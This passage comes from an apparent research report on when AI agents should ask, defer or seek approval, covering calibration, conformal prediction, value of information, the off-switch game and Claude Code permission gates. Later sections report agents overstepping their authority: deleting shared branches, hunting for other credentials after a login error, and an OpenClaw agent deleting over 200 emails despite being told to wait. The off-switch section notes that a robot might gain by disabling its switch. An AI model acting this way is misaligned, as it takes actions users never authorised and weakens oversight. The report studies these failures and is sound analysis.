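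The tests used a simulated web shop and a simulated household, with 100 tasks in each. Matsnev made half the tasks incomplete by removing details. For example, a request for a black leather item lost the words "black" and "leather", and "put a mug on the desk" became "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full original request. For comparison, Matsnev also tested two simpler prompts. Both asked the agent for a single confidence number and told it to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous, but only one kept past confidence numbers in the agent's memory.

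Matsnev scored the decision to ask with F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were about incomplete requests. The table shows averages over five models, and the last row shows the score an agent would get by always asking.

| | Household F1 | Household accuracy | Shop F1 | Shop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number, not remembered | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
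| One number, remembered | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Two numbers | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Using a separate number for each of the two doubts clearly worked better than using a single number. But always asking would have matched the method's F1 in the household and beaten it in the shop, where the method was right about whether to ask only about half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that these models can reliably tell when a request is incomplete.

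The models also differed in how often they asked. In the shop, GPT-5.1 asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests, and GLM-4.7 asked about 83%. In the household, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about 93% of the incomplete requests but also about many complete ones, and it finished only 23% of the tasks, down from 54% and 56% with the simpler prompts. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking in the household, while DeepSeek's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88, so a builder would have to set the threshold separately for each model.

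Rating the request also took effort away from the task. Across all environments and models, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the prompt that asked for two numbers. GPT-5.1's success rate on a set of simulated websites fell much more, from 32.1% to 19.2%. In the failed runs Matsnev read, agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next.

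### A separate agent for the doubt

A second agent can judge whether the first has understood the request. Edwards and Schuster (2026) did this for programming in *Ask or Assume*. They used a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for agents to fix, in which the descriptions lacked important details. One agent explored and edited the code, while the other followed its progress and watched for missing information.

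With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the problems, and a single agent that could also ask questions solved 61.2%. Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that an agent that got the incomplete descriptions and could not ask solved 54.8%, and one with the full descriptions solved 70.4%. The pair therefore recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 percentage points lost because of the missing details.

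The pair also seems to have judged well when not to ask. According to Vaughan, it asked nothing on 31.2% of the problems and solved 76.9% of those. The agent that could not ask solved 77.6% of the same problems, so the details missing from these descriptions can't have mattered much to the pair's decision to go ahead. The pair asked about three questions on each of the other problems.

Edwards and Schuster's result is better evidence than Matsnev's that agents can judge when to ask, because it was scored on working code and not on a label. But they changed two things at once, since the pair of agents had more computation as well as a separate judge. Training is another option. Matsnev reports that Suri and colleagues trained a small model to clarify requests and raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

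### Conformal prediction

Unlike the methods so far, conformal prediction needs neither a well-calibrated number nor a hand-picked threshold. It uses past cases to turn a model's scores into a set of plausible actions, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The agent acts if the set holds one action and asks if it holds more.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n past requests for which the right action is known.
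2. For each one, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. This is high when the model did badly.
3. Choose an error rate ε, sort the recorded numbers from low to high, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new request, keep every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are 99 past requests and the error rate is 10%. The position is then 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th number is 0.8, the agent keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. For the branches, the model might assign 0.55 to deleting the merged ones, 0.30 to deleting those untouched since spring, and 0.15 to deleting only the programmer's own. The agent keeps the first two, so it asks the programmer to choose between them.

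The guarantee holds if the new request is drawn from the same source as the 99 old ones. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the numbers are sorted together, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest old number. Whenever that happens, the right action is in the set. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. A poor model gets larger sets and asks more questions, but the guarantee still holds.

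In 2023 Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robots whose plans came from a language model, in a system called KnowNo. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the robot scored its candidate actions and narrowed them to a set. If the set held only one action, the robot went ahead, and otherwise it asked a person for help. This replaced a hand-picked confidence threshold with an error rate that the operator could choose.

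The guarantee holds only on average over all requests, so the error rate can be higher among the requests where the robot acts without asking. Suppose the overall error rate is 10% and one request in five leaves a single action in the set. All the errors could fall among those requests, and then half of the actions the robot took without asking would be wrong. The method also counts all errors alike, so deleting a colleague's only copy counts the same as deleting a merged branch, unless the builder sets separate error rates or combines the method with the expected-utility rule.

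Conformal prediction also assumes that new requests resemble the old ones, which is hard to satisfy in a task with many steps because each situation depends on what the agent did before. Error rates can add up too. With a 1% error rate at each of 50 steps, the general guarantee is only that the chance of at least one error is no more than 50%. An operator who wants 1% for the whole task needs a much lower rate at each step, which leads to larger prediction sets and more questions.

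Multiplying the confidence at each step doesn't solve this either. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. But the real chance of finishing is 0.5 if both steps need heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other needs tails. An agent that misreads a request at the start is in a similar position, because its later steps may all depend on that reading.

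Later work has tried to address some of these limits. Lin and colleagues list a 2024 method by Liang and colleagues that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult ones in robot planning, and a 2026 method that sets thresholds for several stages of a system together, so that one guarantee covers them all. Of the papers Lin and colleagues reviewed, six used conformal methods for retrieving documents and only one used them for tool calls, even though tool calls are where an agent can do damage.

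### Handing over to a larger model

KnowNo scores every possible action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many, and it always asks a person when it is uncertain. Piatrashyn and colleagues designed ReDAct to avoid both. A small, cheap model proposes each action. If the token probabilities of the proposal show too much uncertainty, a large model reasons through the step again and makes the decision.

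The threshold was set using 100 practice runs so that the small model would call the large one about five times per run. Like conformal prediction, this doesn't need calibrated probabilities, only scores that are higher for worse decisions. The method was then tested on 400 household tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
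| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Large model called at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Large model called when the small one is unsure | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

The small model handed about 15% of its steps to the large model and did about as well as the large model alone, for a little over a third of the cost. But calling the large model at random steps produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement, so most of the gain came from occasionally using a better model, and the uncertainty signal added the other 3.8 points. On 200 tasks in a second environment, a grid with a key and a locked door, the small model completed 85.5% alone, 93.0% with random calls, and 95.0% with calls based on uncertainty. The large model alone completed 99.0%, so the small model still did worse there even when it deferred.

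The signal also tended to come late. In household tasks that were going wrong, the small model grew more uncertain as it got further into a bad plan, so many of its calls to the larger model came near the end. That is acceptable if the larger model can still repair the plan, but not if the agent has already deleted something.

ReDAct addresses uncertainty about how to carry out a task. The household goals in its tests were complete, so a larger model could find a better next step. If the user had typed "put a mug somewhere", the larger model would have had the same incomplete instruction and might only have guessed with more confidence.

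### What developers tell models, and what models do

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) draws the same line between the two kinds of doubt. An agent can fill some gaps in its plan by looking things up, but others are matters of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Anthropic says it trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. It also trains Claude with a constitution that favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

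Anthropic gives no threshold for judging whether an agent has understood a request. It says that an agent that stops to ask every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops to ask may misread the user. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is the pattern one would hope for, but it doesn't show whether the extra questions were the right ones.

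Most tests have found that agents ask too little. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several models on programming tasks and found that they struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. When the models asked, their performance improved by up to 74%. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made programming problems ambiguous, for example by writing "organize" instead of "sort". According to Vaughan's summary, models solved 8.9% of the ambiguous problems on the first try and 89.0% of the same problems once the ambiguity was resolved. The gap is so wide partly because the ambiguity was designed to make guesses fail, whereas real requests often leave out details that don't matter.

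Agents show a similar weakness in web search. The Decoder reports on DiscoBench, a test in which a simulated user gives the agent a clue if it asks a useful question. All eleven recent models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, scored below 50%.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents such as Claude Code and Codex on live computer systems, using 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. The tasks varied in how clear the intention was, how exactly the instruction named its target, and how far the damage could spread, while the safe action stayed the same. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear. Cues about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect. Under the expected-utility rule, greater possible damage should raise the action threshold and make an agent ask more often. Better estimates of p would therefore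 fix only part of the problem.

An agent can also ask too many questions. According to Vaughan, when Edwards and Schuster's pair of agents ran on the model Kimi K2.6, it asked questions on 87% of the problems and averaged 8.7 questions on each, compared with about three for Claude. Both versions solved 69.4% of the problems, so Kimi's users would have answered several times as many questions for the same success rate.

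## What an answer is worth and when in a task to ask

If two models solve the same share of problems but one asks several times as many questions, most of the extra answers can't have been worth much. Decision theory can calculate what an answer is worth before anyone gives it. This value of information is the expected utility of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. Asking makes sense only if this value exceeds the utility lost by asking.

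Suppose an agent is about to delete a batch of branches. With probability 0.7 the programmer wants them gone, and deleting them gains 10. With probability 0.3 somebody still needs them, and deleting them loses 20. Deleting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is better than doing nothing, at 0. If the agent could ask someone who is always right, it would delete the branches only when they are unwanted, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The answer is therefore worth 7 − 1 = 6, and the agent should ask if the interruption loses less than that.

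An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the programmer can restore any branch in a second, a wrong deletion loses almost nothing, so acting at once is worth about 7 and the answer is worth almost nothing, even though the agent is just as unsure as before. Some methods pick the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty about what the user wants, regardless of how much a mistake would matter. Lin and colleagues describe one by Deng and colleagues that asks whenever the expected reduction exceeds the burden of the interaction. It would treat branches that the programmer can restore the same as branches that are lost for good.

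### Estimating the value with a language model

Under Horvitz's expected-utility rule, someone has to set the utility of asking by hand. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model calculate it from the possible answers instead. For a question q with possible answers y, the value is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) · (expected utility of the best action after answer y) − (expected utility of the best action now)

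Before each move, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want, which fixes the best action now and its expected utility.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a short list of possible answers.
3. It predicts how a user with each possible goal would answer, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. For each answer, it estimates the probabilities again as if the user had just given that answer, and finds the best action and its expected utility.
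5. The program averages these utilities, subtracts the utility of acting now and subtracts the cost of a question. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

The first test combined two guessing games in which the agent asked yes-or-no questions. In one, it had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to choose among 15 diseases for a reward of 10, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients. In the second test, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The third test was a simulated web shop where the requests lacked details, as in Matsnev's tests.

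Dong and colleagues compared their method with acting at once, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and used the best for the comparison. By their count, their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the guessing games as the penalty for each question increased. The score counts ten animal games for each diagnosis.

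| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

Because its margins are sometimes small or negative, the new method's main advantage is that it needs no tuning, whereas the best alternative changes from row to row. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold and 14.40 for using all the allowed questions.

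If an agent's probabilities are accurate and it asks only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, it can't do worse on average than an agent that never asks. A score below zero, as in the last row of the table, therefore means that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

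Unlike a confidence threshold, the method adjusts to the stakes. An agent that is 90% sure can gain at most the remaining 10% of the reward by asking more, which is 0.1 for an animal and 1 for a diagnosis. In one medical example with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The method estimated that another question was worth 0.70 at that point, continued to the thirteenth and correctly diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% sure, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The confidence rule would have asked 17 questions.

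The tests used simulated answers, ready-made lists of possible actions, and the same penalty for the tenth question as for the first. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a deletion gains 10 if both the programmer and a colleague agree and loses 20 otherwise, and each independently agrees with probability 0.6. After one yes, deleting is still worth only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a single question can't change the decision and has no value. Asking both is worth 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 before subtracting the penalties for asking, but an agent that looks one question ahead would ask neither.

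### When the answer is wrong

People who answer make mistakes, and the value of asking them falls accordingly. Return to the deletion that gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3. Suppose a reviewer approves every good deletion but stops only a share d of the bad ones. Then asking is worth

7 − 6 × (1 − d) − cost of asking = 1 + 6d − cost of asking

Since acting at once is worth 1, a review that catches a fraction d of bad deletions adds 6d, minus the loss from asking. Before subtracting that loss, a perfect reviewer adds 6, one who catches half the bad deletions adds 3, and one who approves everything adds nothing. If an interruption loses 1, asking is worthwhile only when the reviewer catches more than one bad deletion in six.

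Reviewers also stop good actions. If they stop a share f of the good deletions, the gain drops by another 7f, to 6d − 7f minus the cost. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin stops half of the good deletions and half of the bad ones, so the gain before the cost is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, and the agent would do better to delete without asking.

A poor reviewer does more harm when the agent would otherwise do nothing. If the deletion is good with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, acting without asking is worth −2, so an agent with no reviewer should do nothing. Asking is then worth 6 − 8 × (1 − d) = 8d − 2. The table shows what a review adds before subtracting the loss from asking, assuming the reviewer approves all good deletions.

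| Share of bad deletions the reviewer stops | Good with probability 0.7 | Good with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | −2 |

In the second column, asking an inattentive reviewer only wastes time, because the agent would have deleted the branches anyway. In the third, asking one leads to deletions that would not otherwise have happened. A designer who adds a confirmation step for riskier actions therefore needs to know d, which researchers have measured in experiments described later in this report.

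### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same calculation to study whether a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot that aims to maximize a person's utility has three options. It can act without consulting the person, which gives the person a utility U that the robot can only estimate. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

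If the person allows exactly the actions that help, waiting gives U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting directly or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the action could either help or harm. The gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit in the good cases and the expected loss in the bad ones. For the deletion with a 0.7 chance of being good, these are 7 and 6, so the gain is 6, the same as the value of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their result is exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

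Waiting for the person's choice can help the robot only if that choice depends on U. If the off switch were pressed at random, as by a reviewer who tosses a coin, waiting would never be better than the robot's best choice alone. If the robot is completely certain of U, it gains nothing from waiting even when the person is perfectly rational, and it loses by waiting if the person might choose wrongly.

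Between these extremes, the paper models a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more erratic choices. With β = 10, the person allows the good deletion 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting gains 3.4. With β = 100, the figures are 52% and 45%, and waiting loses slightly.

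If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the probability of permission rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. The second is the robot's expected loss if those overrulings were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

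In the paper's simulation of a designer with many customers, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it could know. Extra uncertainty, which a designer might add to make a robot easier to correct, made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Too little uncertainty makes a robot hard to correct, and the language models that overstated their confidence by 24 points or more in Matsnev's tests have this problem.

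The game has only one round, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

### Waiting for a better moment

The calculations so far treat the burden of asking as fixed, but it depends on what the person is doing. Horvitz measured one part of this by having LookOut record how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service by hand. The delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, levelling off for longer messages. One user's sample covers messages of up to about 2,500 characters and delays of under ten seconds.

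LookOut used a default version of this curve to decide how long to hold back an offer. It could also fit a curve to its user's habits, or the user could set a fixed delay. Horvitz presents no test of whether people accepted more offers when LookOut waited. The method also relies on message length, a signal specific to reading email, to estimate when the reader will be free.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) gives a more general rule for notifications, which compares how much an interruption now would disrupt the person with how much they would lose by finding out later. The disruption is an average over what the person might be doing, such as writing with full concentration or browsing, weighted by the probability of each. A program estimates these probabilities from the calendar, the time of day, the software in use and the sound in the room. The loss from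 waiting depends on how quickly the news loses value and how long it will be before the person looks anyway.

For example, suppose an email is urgent with probability 0.2, and an urgent email loses 1 unit of value for every minute of delay. The expected loss is 0.2 units per minute, so if the reader would otherwise check the inbox in 30 minutes, an alert now prevents an expected loss of 6 units. Suppose also that the interruption loses 10 units if the reader is concentrating and 1 if not. If the probability of concentration is 0.8, the expected loss from interrupting is 8.2 units, which is more than 6, so the program should wait. If the probability is 0.5, the expected loss is 5.5 units, and the program should send the alert.

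The same rule can justify grouping messages. Two emails might each be worth 5 to hear about now, while the disruption from an alert counts as 8 on the same scale. Neither email justifies an alert by itself, but one alert about both is worthwhile if its disruption counts as less than 10. Horvitz and his co-authors warn that adding up the values overstates the benefit when the messages are about the same thing. An agent with several small questions could similarly save them for one interruption.

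Their email system, PRIORITIES, estimated urgency with a classifier trained on about 1,500 messages. One author rated the urgency of 200 emails by hand, and the ratings correlated at 0.9 with the program's. That is a good result for one person's inbox, but it tests only the estimated harm of waiting. The paper has no comparable test of the estimated harm of interrupting, which is harder to observe.

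### How quickly an answer loses value

Waiting has a different cost when the agent keeps working. An unread email stays the same, but an agent that continues on a guess builds more and more on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information, C(t). The agent can't undo those actions, so

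VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

If an answer was worth 6 at the start and half the actions since then depend on it, the answer is now worth at most 3.

They tested this on 84 tasks with missing details, in more than 6,000 runs with four models. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the researchers inserted the missing detail as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The table shows the results for one of three sets of tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions each. Each score is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. A missing goal means the request left out what to produce, and a missing input means it left out which data to use.

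| When the missing detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the actions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal after the first action or two helped agents almost as much as knowing it from the start. By 30% of the way through the task, only about a quarter of that benefit was left. An answer about the input helped less at the start and no longer helped by 70%. At 90%, agents did worse with it than without it. No row covers more than 28 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences may be noise. In a set of software repair tasks, telling the agent about a missing rule still helped at 90%, with a score of 0.68 compared with 0.56 without it.

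Asking immediately isn't always best, because an agent may be able to find the answer by looking. The bound suggests how much it can look at before asking. Listing the branches and checking which are merged doesn't depend on what "old" means, so the agent can do both without reducing the value of the user's answer. It can then ask a better question, such as whether to include the ten unmerged branches.

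Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose when to ask in 300 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was missing, both models that asked did so after an answer had lost most of its value.

### Placing confirmations in a long task

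People can also catch errors that the agent hasn't noticed, if it stops to let them check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip, editing an image and filling a shopping cart. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, they mostly followed the same pattern:

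1. Confirmation: they compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. Diagnosis: if it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. Correction: they told the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step on.

Zhou and colleagues then treated the placement of confirmations as a scheduling problem, with the aim of minimizing the expected time until the task is right. Suppose the user has checked everything up to step i and the next check comes at step j. The expected remaining time is

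T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) · T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [inspect steps i+1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + T*(m−1)]

T*(j) is the shortest expected time from step j onward, given the best choice of later checks. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best next check from each point. The time it takes to write a correction doesn't affect the schedule, because the user has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

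The trade-off is easier to see if we ask whether to add one check after step h of a stretch of n steps. Let P_h be the probability that the first h steps are all correct. The equation above implies that the extra check saves time when

P_h · t_confirm < (1 − P_h) · (n − h) · t_redo + (P_h − P_n) · h · t_inspect

The left side is the time spent on an extra confirmation when the first part is fine. If the first part has an error, the early check replaces the later one. The first term on the right is the work the agent avoids repeating when the error is in the first part. The second term is the inspection the user avoids when the error is in the second part, since the user has already checked the first.

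For instance, suppose a task has eight steps that are each correct 91% of the time, and that confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. A check halfway adds 6.9 seconds on average and saves 15.2. If each step is correct 99% of the time, the check adds 9.6 seconds and saves only 2.0, so it is better to check at the end. In the paper's simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after almost every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it was 99%.

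The main study compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked, with errors planted by the researchers. Tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds with intermediate checks and 264.70 with one at the end, a 13.54% reduction. Participants spent more time on confirmations in total, but 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. They also completed each confirmation 38% faster because they had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred to check at the end.

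Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. All the trials in the time comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have none, and extra checks would only slow those down. The researchers derived that accuracy from their own preliminary runs of agents. Under the same model, more reliable agents would need fewer checks.

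The placement of the checks also mattered less than their number. In simulations, checks at random steps did almost as well as the calculated schedule, provided there were about the right number. The model's least realistic assumption is that users always find the error when they check (d = 1 in the earlier notation). In the first study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials.

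### Asking before the damage is done

Zhou and colleagues measure an error by the time it takes to repair, which works for mistakes in a shopping cart. But they point out that an agent can also email the wrong person or permanently delete a file, so they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

Lin and colleagues make the related argument that deferring is worth most before the agent commits itself, and less as side effects accumulate. An irreversible action removes some of the ways the task could have ended well, and a person who takes over afterwards can't restore them. Waiting may show whether the agent needs help, but the agent may take such an action in the meantime. Two runs can therefore be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would rescue one and nothing would rescue the other. An alarm that goes off when failure becomes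 likely would go off in both. Lin and colleagues argue this rather than measure it, but the results of Gulati and colleagues fit the argument, as does the small model's tendency in ReDAct to call for help late in runs that were already going wrong.

The person or system that takes over must also be better at the decision. Lin and colleagues describe a rule from research on learning to defer, under which a system hands over a case only if its own expected loss exceeds the other's plus the loss caused by asking. For an unmerged branch that a colleague wrote, the colleague is more likely than the programmer to meet this condition.

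Stepping in can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a test in which a small model answered questions and the system rolled it back whenever the predicted risk of failure passed a threshold. The model succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, and between 43% and 54% of the time with it, across six thresholds. The test covered only one model, and a rollback, unlike an answer from the user, gives the model no new information. But the loss has the same cause as the 7f in the reviewer formula, which is that the system stopped some good runs.

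In the branch example, the agent should clearly ask before the first deletion. It can list, compare and sort the branches first, and the answer will still be worth 6. Once the agent has deleted the only copy of a colleague's work, the programmer's answer about that branch is worth nothing.

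## How permission gates decide which actions need approval

An agent that should ask before deleting anything may never ask, as happened with Gemini 3 Flash in tests by Gulati and colleagues. Builders therefore put a permission gate between the agent and its tools. The gate checks each tool call and lets it run, blocks it or shows it to the user. To do this, it has to determine whether the user has authorised the action, which an estimate of the user's goal doesn't establish.

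### Wanting a result and authorising an action

Someone can want a result without having authorised every way of getting it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague.

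In those two cases the agent may also have misread the goal, but in a third it understood the goal. It hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A working credential would have helped with the task, but the user hadn't said the agent could use one meant for something else. A clarifying question about the goal would not have helped, because the agent needed confirmation that it could use the credential. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, also separates clarification from authorisation. A model must choose between acting, asking for authorisation, requesting missing information and refusing, and it may not request information merely to get permission.

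An agent may act without approval even when it has been clearly told to wait. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an autonomous agent called OpenClaw to a large email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. On the real one, it deleted more than 200 emails and did not stop when Yue told it to from a phone, so Yue had to run to the computer. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* summarises Yue's explanation that the size of the inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses an overlong conversation to make room. If so, the instruction to wait may have been lost because it existed only in the conversation.

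### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents exceed their users' authorisation, counting violations even when they did no harm. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a test for completion and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. The test environment did not block forbidden actions, but every task could be completed without them. The agent could contact a simulated user, who approved what was in scope and refused the rest.

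Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (software that runs a model and connects it to tools). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Across combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6% (GLM 5.3).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. That conclusion is too strong for ordinary work, because every task contained some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a shortcut that was easier than the permitted route. But the researchers counted only the actions on each task's list, so they missed any other overreach.

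More capable agents did not overstep less. Across the 24 combinations, completion rate did not correlate with how often agents overstepped, and GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks but overstepped the most. Extra reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped slightly less when the forbidden action caused direct harm (17.9% of runs) than when it didn't (20.8%), but that difference could be chance.

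Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. After adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area, consultations were associated with 40% lower odds of overstepping. But the simulated user always refused forbidden actions, while real users sometimes approve them. Agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways. Zhang and colleagues say studies with real people are needed before treating the difference as an effect of asking.

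Stating the limits explicitly also helps. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of cases without the statement and never with it. The other models they compared also overstepped more without it. Agents seem able to follow a boundary they have been given but poor at inferring one, and most people don't list everything an agent mustn't do when they make a request.

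### One tool call through Claude Code

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual design of a permission gate. Deny rules come first and always block dangerous actions. Allow rules then pass low-risk actions, and a person decides on the rest. The designer sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

Claude Code has several permission modes built on this pattern. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each one lets the agent do without a prompt:

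| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project, and a few other actions that need no approval |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that the classifier approves |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the classifier's checks |
| Don't ask | Reading project files and using tools approved in advance; the software denies everything else |
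| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without checks |

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless someone has set another mode. In auto mode, a second model called a permission classifier reviews the actions that the user would review in manual mode.

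Suppose the programmer is in auto mode and types "clean up old branches". The agent first requests a list of the branches and then requests the deletion of ten of them from the shared server. Claude Code puts each tool call through the same steps, and the first step that applies decides the matter:

1. **Permission rules.** The programmer or their employer may have written rules to allow, deny or always ask about certain commands. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, because those commands would then skip the classifier.
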